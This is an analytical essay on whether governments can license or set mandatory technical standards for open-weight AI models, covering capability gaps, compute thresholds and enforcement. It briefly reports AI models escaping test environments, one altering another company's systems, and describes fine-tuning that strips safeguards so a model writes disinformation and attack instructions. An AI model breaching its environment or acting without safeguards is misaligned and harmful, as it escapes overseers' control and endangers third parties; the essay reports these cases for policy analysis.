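# Licensing and mandatory technical standards for open-weight AI models: can they be enforced, and would they help?

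## Open weights, licences and technical standards

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download, copy and change it. Since 2023 some lawmakers, researchers and AI companies have proposed that governments license the most capable AI models or hold them to technical standards. Governments already use both tools for broadcasting, medicines and aircraft. The tools are harder to apply to open weights, because a regulator can take a broadcaster off the air but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Critics conclude that a government could license open-weight models but would achieve very little by doing so. Supporters reply that a check at release matters more for these models, because release is the last moment at which a rule can apply to every copy.

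### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions, and this process takes most of the computing needed to make a model. The trained weights are stored in a file, which is enough to run the model when combined with a fairly short program that sets the order of the arithmetic. Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion weights. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 470 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

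Running a model takes more computing power than storing its weights. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much capability is lost on smaller hardware: the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of a widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below.

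Someone who has a copy of an open-weight model can run it offline, and nothing they type goes back to the developer. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to fit on the handset. Users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model a language or a trade, but it can also remove safeguards, the features a developer builds in to stop the model helping with harmful tasks. The result is a derivative, a modified model with its own weights, which its maker can publish just as the first developer did. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that copies of a popular release soon appear on mirror sites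 and file-sharing networks.

"Open weights" and "open source" mean different things, though they are often used as synonyms. Open-source software comes with the human-readable code from which a programmer could rebuild it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would include its training data, or at least a full description of the data. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied what the standard definition of open source requires. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that even sorting models into open and closed misleads policymakers, because data, code, weights, computing power and operating records can each be more or less open. They have a point, but the weights matter most for licensing, because outsiders need them to run the model and developers cannot undo their publication.

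### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a partner's, so every user request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can scan requests for signs of misuse, block an answer, ban a customer, fix a safeguard the same day someone finds a way around it, or withdraw the model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor use or ban users on copies that other people run, because both require control over access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, treats this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The effects of training a model to refuse harmful requests remain in the published weights, but people who hold the weights can often reverse them easily. The developer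 can still run its own hosted version with every protection switched on, but those protections cover only the customers who choose that version.

AISI also identifies benefits of open weights, several of which arise because the provider loses control of the model. The provider cannot alter or retire a model that a hospital or ministry has downloaded and built on. Organisations can keep sensitive data in-house by hosting a model themselves. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs direct access to weights.

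### Permission, standards and lighter duties

"Licence" has two meanings in this field. One is a government licence, which permits an activity that would otherwise be illegal. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, traces such licences back through an English act of 1552 that required them for alehouses in order to curb "abuses and disorders". In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he stresses that a licence both shuts out those who lack one and places duties on those who hold one. Under an AI licensing regime, a developer would need permission before training, releasing or running a model, depending on the law.

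The debate over whether to license open-weight models is about government permission. A copyright licence, by contrast, is a private set of terms on which a developer lets others use its work. The MIT licence permits almost anything, while Meta's licence for its Llama models adds restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5 "unrestricted" and those of Google's Gemma 4 "restricted use". No government approves such terms, and developers struggle to enforce them once copies spread.

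A mandatory technical standard is a property or test result that the law requires of every covered model. Wheeler's example from the FCC is Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that had to meet the agency's criteria because it gave off a weak radio signal. The rule governed the toy's effects on the airwaves and left its design to the manufacturer. A similar AI standard might require tests to show that a model does not help users build weapons, and let the developer decide how to achieve that. A standard can apply without a licensing system, with penalties for anyone who breaks it, or a regulator can make meeting it a condition of getting a licence.

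Lawmakers also have weaker tools, which people sometimes lump in with licensing:

- Registration obliges a developer to tell the government that a model exists and who is responsible for it.
- Disclosure obliges a developer to publish or report information, such as test results or a safety plan.
- Auditing brings in an outsider to check whether the developer has done what it promised or what the law demands.

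None of them, taken alone, gives an official the power to refuse a release.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea of licensing AI models reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He asked Congress to set up an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted by Brookings) and could revoke licences. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a similar call soon afterwards. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, listed licensing as one way a government might enforce safety standards on the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing regime in the legislative framework they announced that September.

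These proposals are no longer current. They were made when the strongest models were closed and came from a handful of American companies. Licensing suits that setting because there are few applicants, all are easy to find, and each can switch its product off. Wheeler had already identified the difficulty of licensing in other settings by February 2024. He wrote that the FCC had issued more than three million licences to use the airwaves and still had to hunt down pirate stations, including one run from an ordinary laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. He expected "pirate AI" as well, because capable models were already free to download. He also objected that licences enrich whoever holds them. He wanted to keep the standards and the agency from Altman's proposal but drop the licence.

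Wheeler assumed that the free models would be "smaller and less powerful" than the licensed ones. How far that is still true affects every other question about licensing.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a length of time. They take an open-weight model's score on some set of tests, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the days between the two releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, 29 days after Kimi's release, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap grows daily and drops when someone publishes a stronger open-weight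 model, so two correct estimates made a few weeks apart can differ.

Other groups use different measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, along with a cybersecurity version of the index. AISI measures hacking skill, and Mozilla measures how long a task a model can complete. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's US government counterpart, applied its own aggregate measure to the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

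| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability, average | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| May 2026 | Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
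| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some policy papers, including those by Nobel and colleagues and CFG, still use the three-month average, but Epoch AI has since replaced it with an average of four months.

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, the easiest within reach of a data analyst and the hardest meant for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the second, the models attempted a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight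 on this result because it had fewer simulations than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. Unlike well-guarded real networks, the simulated ones also had no defenders fighting back. Through most of 2025, AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

Even with a steady gap between open and closed models, the models people can download keep getting stronger. On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the four-to-seven-month gap had broadly held, but that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model that was at the frontier in June on three new simulations. Price is not a major obstacle. In the July study, a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19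 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The gap between open and closed models varies widely by task. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on AISI's short tasks, by more than seven on the long simulated attack and by about eight on CAISI's general measure. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat the leading closed models at building web pages when it appeared in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But that same month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest closed models at hacking. A regulator worried about a particular harm should therefore use the gap in that field rather than the average. Even the figures for a single field are uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of the scores behind Epoch AI's cyber estimate come from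 only a few tests, and Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score privately well before they released anything.

It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's estimate of the average general gap grew from three months to four. Open-weight models seem to have stayed two to ten months behind since the start of 2025, depending on the model and the test.

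Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names the GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen families. By Mozilla's count, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight models built in China. The US government debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026. Raschka estimates that it is about six months behind the best closed models and three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

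## What a licence for open weights would have to achieve

A common objection to licensing open-weight models grants that a government could set up such a regime, and holds that it would be senseless to do so. The reasoning has five steps:

1. A government can forbid developers to publish weights without its permission.
2. Once a licensed developer publishes the weights, it controls no copy except its own.
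3. Anyone who modifies a copy can undo what the developer did to meet the standard, so the modified model need not meet it.
4. People who intend harm can get a modified copy, or a similar model that no regulator reviewed.
5. Law-abiding developers and users therefore bear the cost of the regime, while harm barely falls.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) summarises and rejects a version of this view, that safety controls on open models "would be pointless".

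The argument fails to distinguish between granting a licence and refusing one. If a regulator grants the licence, copies spread, people alter them, and the standard no longer binds anyone in practice. If the regulator refuses and the developer obeys, there are no copies to alter. Whether the regime works then depends on whether the people who would have misused the model can find an equally capable one elsewhere.

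Some supporters of licensing start from the same facts as the critics. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) accept that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get around built-in safeguards. They conclude that developers should have to demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it more widely. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares AI models to aircraft in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to see that a dangerous release is "blocked or reversed". An open-weight release can be blocked but not reversed. An aviation authority can ground a plane that turns out to be faulty, but a regulator of open weights gets one decision per model and has to make it before release.

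### Three questions inside "feasible"

People who argue about whether licensing is feasible are often asking different questions: whether a government can enact and run the rule, whether it can make people obey, or whether obedience would reduce the harm. Radio shows that the answers can differ. The FCC can run a licensing system, but enforcing it takes more work. Wheeler describes in Brookings how the agency sends out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to track down pirate stations. The licences still do their basic job of preventing interference because a pirate transmitter can be located by its broadcasts, but a language model running on a laptop emits no such signal.

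*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford University, makes a similar distinction. The paper assesses whether people can comply with each proposed AI rule, and whether compliance would materially reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. It divides the first question into technical feasibility, which is whether engineers have agreed methods for carrying out the rule, and institutional feasibility, which is whether the executive branch has the capacity to develop and apply it. It deliberately leaves out political feasibility, which is whether Congress would pass the law.

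#### Enacting and running the regime

Politicians have found open models harder to regulate than closed ones. Just Security reports that California's bill SB 1047 met an intense backlash for covering open models, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights covered only closed models.

The Trump administration has since come close to licensing. MacCarthy calls its review programme for new models voluntary in name only, because a company that declines risks export controls or some other intervention. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, described the government's framework as a licensing system in practice, but noted that it was unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered. The programme MacCarthy described in August apparently left out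 open weights. The American case is therefore good evidence that a government can set up something like a licence, but so far only for the models that are easiest to license. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, nevertheless treats a licence for weights as a real possibility, and wants it to include free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech.

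Guha and colleagues expect such a regime to be hard to run. Regulators test a product best when they know how people will use it. Crash tests work because engineers can imitate common road accidents, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with a general-purpose language model. Updates can also change a model's behaviour, so the regulator must decide which ones require a new licence. With open weights, people outside the original developer make many of the changes. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already held over 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote in 2023, and an agency that tried to license every derivative would be overwhelmed.

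Guha and colleagues do find one working precedent in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which by October 2022 had approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI and was exploring ways to approve some later updates in advance. But each device has a narrow purpose, and they doubt that the FDA's methods and timetable would suit the most advanced general models. The timetable is a particular problem for open weights. In 2018 the FDA took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by roughly two to ten months, so someone else could publish an equivalent model before a review of that length ended.

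#### Making people obey

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement and train their models anyway. Governments could try to catch them by monitoring data centres, but would have to monitor more closely as training became cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that licensing only the largest models might be more practical, but argue that governments would still need "extraordinary powers" unless every capable developer chose to comply. They therefore dispute a step in the case for licensing that most of its critics accept, which is that governments could control who trains the models.

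Guha and colleagues argue against requiring a licence to build a model, and their case is weaker against a licence to publish one. A developer can train a model in secret, but a company that releases weights wants people to use them, so it announces the release under its own name. A regulator can therefore find a domestic company without surveillance. It will struggle with foreign companies and with anyone who posts weights anonymously, and Guha and colleagues agree that licensing is especially easy to evade in these cases. They point to export controls, where governments found software so hard to track that they turned to controlling hardware instead. They also expect foreign developers to find customers among people left without a model by strict domestic licensing.

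*AI Goes Off the Grid* (Sokhansanj, 2025) focuses more on what happens after release, when people run models on their own machines. Current AI rules mostly assume that an identifiable company can see how people use a model and step in. No company can do this when the model runs on a home computer. Officials could find out what the owner was doing only by monitoring personal computers, which Sokhansanj considers impractical and a violation of people's rights. He also doubts that border controls would work, because people can bring a model into a country with a single download or on a drive carried by hand, and then never have to contact a foreign server again to use it.

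Sokhansanj also ran a small test on twelve models. He asked each for a post giving a false date for the 2024 US presidential election, and for another urging violent revolution in China. The ordinary models on his laptop all produced the election post, some with a warning, and refused the other request. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to remove its safeguards produced both, and included instructions for attacks. The models he ran locally were different from those he reached over the internet, so the results can't support his conclusion that running a model locally changes how it behaves. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-8B is more useful because, although it rests on just two requests, it is a clear case of a modified copy doing what the original would not.

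His argument applies best to small models. The strongest open-weight models when he wrote, such as DeepSeek-R1, had to run on several servers in a data centre, and he accepts that the expense and physical presence of data centres make oversight easier. People who don't use a data centre still have to accept a weaker model, although he expects the gap to shrink.

#### Reducing the harm

Licensing might not reduce harm much even if a regulator ran it well and every domestic developer obeyed. Guha and colleagues think technical and institutional obstacles may make it "nearly impossible" for licensing to reduce the risks of general-purpose models. They also suspect that lawmakers sometimes regulate the wrong thing. Their main example is an unpublished study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave students without scientific training an hour with several chatbots.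 The chatbots suggested four viruses that might cause a pandemic and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues reply that Wikipedia has much the same pointers, and that controlling laboratories and the suppliers of raw materials might be more effective.

The reply depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. It was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but the comparison with Wikipedia has to be repeated as models improve. Amodei, writing in 2026, thinks the danger to computer security is already real and that biological danger may soon follow.

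The critics' argument that licensing would gain little time has become stronger. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor thought licensing could buy a few years at most before training became so cheap that too many people could do it to police. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) recommends resilience, the ability of a society to withstand and recover from harm, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between the most advanced capabilities and those available to the public at a few months at most. It attributes this to open-weight models and to the wide access that leading companies sell to their closed models.

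*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) finds that controlling the spread of models becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control hinders good uses as well as bad ones. It still presents adaptation as a complement to control rather than a replacement for it. Markus Anderljung, a co-author, had led the 2023 paper that listed licensing among the ways to enforce safety standards.

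### Where supporters disagree

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts that people can strip the safeguards from open models, sometimes within minutes. He still wants a mandatory review, largely because models can also cause damage that nobody intended, especially when they work as agents, taking actions through other software. During a security test in 2026, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a contractor had set up the test wrongly, and it altered another company's systems. The open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment but did not intrude on anyone else's site. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version of Muse Spark, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that should exempt it from testing.

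The critics' argument is much weaker when the concern is accidents rather than deliberate misuse. A business that downloads a model to handle its invoices has no reason to remove a safeguard that stops the model from attacking other computers. If a review leads the developer to add such a safeguard, everyone who runs the model as published benefits, even though a criminal can remove it.

MacCarthy's reply on deliberate misuse is less convincing. He points out that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. That may be a reason to treat open and closed models alike, but it also means that blocking an open-weight release achieves less, because would-be misusers can turn to closed models instead. He also responds to the claim that anyone can get a copy, arguing that a ban could reach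 the websites and cloud companies through which most people use open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise expects controls to work after publication only if they target the right chokepoints.

In a July 2026 statement by Amodei, Anthropic opposed a ban on open-weight models and described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. The company wants all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to pass mandatory safety tests before release. Amodei agrees with the critics that forbidding American businesses to use a model would do nothing about misuse, since the people to worry about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological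 weapons, for its own safety. On his account, the critics' conclusion is roughly correct for a regime that covers one country but wrong for one that covers every leading developer.

Both camps have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and could gain from limits on free competitors, although Amodei denies that this is his goal. Nvidia's chips run both open and closed models. The company helped lead the campaign that MacCarthy thinks was partly responsible for keeping open models out of the American review.

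### Putting numbers on "senseless"

Most of these disagreements are about amounts: how many dangerous releases a regulator would stop, how many people would be left without a substitute, and for how long. A simple formula makes the claim that licensing is senseless possible to test, at least for deliberate misuse:

**net benefit = p × s × D × h − C**

- p is the chance that the regime blocks the release of a dangerous model.
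- s is the share of would-be misusers who have no equally capable alternative.
- D is the number of months until an equally capable model is openly available anyway.
- h is the harm avoided for each month in which all would-be misusers go without the model.
- C is the cost of the regime, in the same units as the harm.

Licensing is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a licensing regime has an 80% chance of blocking a dangerous model, that a quarter of would-be misusers have no equally capable alternative, and that an equally capable model appears six months later. Then 0.8 × 0.25 × 6 = 1.2, so the regime prevents as much harm as stopping all misuse of the model for 1.2 months. If that misuse would cause $100 million of damage a month, the regime is worthwhile if it costs less than $120 million per dangerous model reviewed.

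The result changes a lot with the inputs, all of which are invented here:

| Case | p | s | D (months) | Months of harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Regulator misses most dangerous models | 0.3 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.45 |
| Nearly all misusers have an alternative | 0.8 | 0.05 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Equal model appears after two months | 0.8 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Equal model appears after three years | 0.8 | 0.25 | 36 | 7.2 |

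The three-year case is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor thought possible in 2023, and the two-month case is closer to their current view. The benefit in the two-month case is one-eighteenth as large, even though the regulator does its job equally well in both.

D is the time until somebody else publishes a match for the particular model that the regulator blocked. If a leading company wanted to publish its newest closed model, D would be about the same as the gap between open and closed models, and a refusal might delay access to that level of capability by two to ten months. For most applicants D would be much shorter. Blocking Amazon's Ergo, for example, would have caused no delay, at least in general capability, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already free to download. Amodei's condition that testing be global matters so much because D depends on how long a developer outside the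 regime takes to catch up, and that time grows as the regime takes in more of the leading developers.

The value of h depends partly on what defenders do with the extra time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends making the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods before a new capability spreads widely. A few months may be enough to fix much vulnerable software. They would not be enough for biology if Amodei is right that an attacker could turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a defence takes years even in the best case. A month without such a weapon would still be very valuable, because a single attack could kill so many people, but the world would be only slightly better protected when the delay ended.

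C includes more than paperwork. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licensing would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so that one flaw in a popular model could expose thousands of products at once. Howard argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than people limited to a restricted service, and that licensing would keep full access to a very few. Guha and colleagues add that outsiders find faults more easily in open systems, and that approval can become very expensive. They cite a median of $985 million to bring a new medicine to market, but that figure covers all research and development, so it greatly overstates the cost of review alone.

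Harmless models also add to C, because their developers have to prepare an application and wait for an answer. If a regulator examined fifty safe models for every dangerous one it found, it would have to weigh the cost of fifty-one reviews, and of the delays to fifty useful products, against the 1.2 months of harm avoided in the example.

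## Deciding which models need a licence

A licensing law needs a trigger, a test that developers can use to tell whether the law covers them. The trigger should catch dangerous models without causing many needless reviews. The main candidates are the amount of computing used in training, the model's measured abilities, the developer's size, and the model's purpose.

None of the laws in the table below requires a licence to publish weights. They place lighter duties on advanced models, but a licensing law would need a similar rule for deciding which models it covers. The European figures come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. The New York figure comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The last row comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*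 (2026), a proposal for legislation.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 operations, if the model produces language, or images or video from text | In force since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations, or any model the Commission designates | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
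| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue over $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| President Biden's executive order of 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
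| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations, if the developer also has over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Proposed in June 2026 |

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train a model. The figure 10^25 stands for a 1 followed by 25 zeros. For many large language models, the Commission accepts a quick estimate:

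**training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens**

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data, counted again each time the model reads them. Some models use only a fraction of their weights on each token, and for these the estimate should include only the weights in use. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its weights on each token, and Alibaba reported training it on about 36 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's higher threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open-weight models when it came out in December 2024, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 on DeepSeek's figures. Later stages of training would add to both totals, but probably not enough to reach the threshold.

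Compute has a great practical advantage because developers have to plan it, so they know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The AI Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross its compute threshold. A regulator of open weights could use that warning to arrange a review well before publication. The regulator's workload would depend heavily on where the threshold is set. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might be.

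A developer near the threshold has several ways to stay under it. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a developer could in good faith report 9.9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took almost 1.3 × 10^25. Some computing doesn't count, such as computing used in research that leads to more efficient training methods. A developer that trains on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model, must count the computing used to produce that text, including any text it discarded, unless the data are public. It could therefore lower its total by publishing the data.

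A developer could also give a false figure for its compute. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that the AI Act relies on developers to declare their own compute and that regulators have no means of checking. He wrote in April, before the Commission gained the power to demand information and evaluate models itself. A developer's figure is slightly easier to check for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because anyone can count the weights in a published file. But the calculation also needs the number of training tokens, which isn't in the file, so a regulator would still have to trust the developer for that number or get its records.

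### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers need less and less computing to achieve the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ 6^t operations in t years. The table applies this formula to a capability that now takes 10^26 operations, and also gives the cost of renting the chips.

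| Time from now | Operations needed | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | $112 million |
| 15 months | 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 | $520,000 |
| 4 years | 7.7 × 10^22 | $87,000 |

The costs assume Nvidia's H100 chip running at half its top speed, as in one of the Commission's worked examples, and a rent of $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek used when it costed V3. They leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and they assume that chips get no cheaper. The rate of progress is uncertain too. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* cites a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to train an image-recognition model between 2012 and 2019, or only about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, a threshold would take more than four years to become ten times too high, and lawmakers could keep up.

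The same essay used the open-weight model Falcon to show how cheap training had become by 2023. Falcon's developer ran 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or 552,960 chip-hours. At the essay's prices of $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. The essay's estimate of under $1 million therefore holds only near the bottom of the range, though bulk buyers may pay less. The developer trained the 40-billion-weight model on about a trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.4 × 10^23 operations. On the assumptions in the table, a run of that size would now cost about $270,000.

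Matching what Falcon could do should cost far less than repeating the run. Gains of sixfold a year over three and a half years would cut the cost to about $500, and threefold gains would cut it to about $6,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and the sixfold rate may not hold for models this small, but a hobbyist could afford either. Competing with the leading models costs far more. DeepSeek put the chip time for V3 at about $5.6 million, not counting the research that came before.

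A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that the 10^26 threshold is already too high. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's proposal for shared limits on AI development. He wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with less than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The total includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) noted on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Even so, a company could now publish the weights of a model close to the frontier without crossing California's threshold.

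Lowering the threshold could bring in many smaller companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to a 10^25 threshold in a bill that Anthropic drafted. In a post carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later added that the threshold was about 100 times below what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days afterwards suggests that this gap is exaggerated, because a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is less than ten times above the threshold. But Sacks is right that the threshold would cover more companies over time. Crossing it takes about $11 million of chip time, which many start-ups can raise, and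 more of them will cross it as chips get cheaper.

A fixed threshold gets worse over time because developers can build dangerous capabilities with less compute, while ordinary commercial models grow large enough to exceed it. If lawmakers lowered it fast enough to keep covering the same capability, within two years they would be regulating anyone with about $3 million to spend, and within four years anyone with the price of a good car. At that point, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* expected there to be too many developers to police.

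The threshold could instead rise with the frontier, as it partly does under the AI Act. The 10^25 figure only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects that level to rise over time, and a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model falls short of it. This approach suits open-weight models less well than closed ones. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier, so their developers will often have a good argument that their models aren't among the most advanced. But a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network is still dangerous after a better closed model comes out. The Commission can address this by designating a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or by changing the threshold to reflect better algorithms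 or hardware.

### Measuring what the model can do

A capability trigger would apply to any model that scores above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking or biological knowledge. It would cover a small, efficient model that a compute threshold misses, and leave out a large one without dangerous abilities. Size alone is a rough guide. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argue that such different models should not fall under one rule. Anthropic proposes a compute threshold for now, but accepts that lawmakers may later need one based on capability.

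The tests have to be run on the finished model. OpenAI's proposal relied partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. That doesn't measure the capability a model gains in later stages. In Anthropic's figures, as Radar Digital reports them, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's general index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The differences came largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

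A developer could publish an open-weight model before the later stages of training, while it still scores below the licensing threshold, and other people could finish the training. A developer could also get a lower score by testing badly, for example by allowing the model one attempt at each of AISI's short hacking tasks instead of the five AISI allows. No set of tests can cover abilities that nobody thought to look for.

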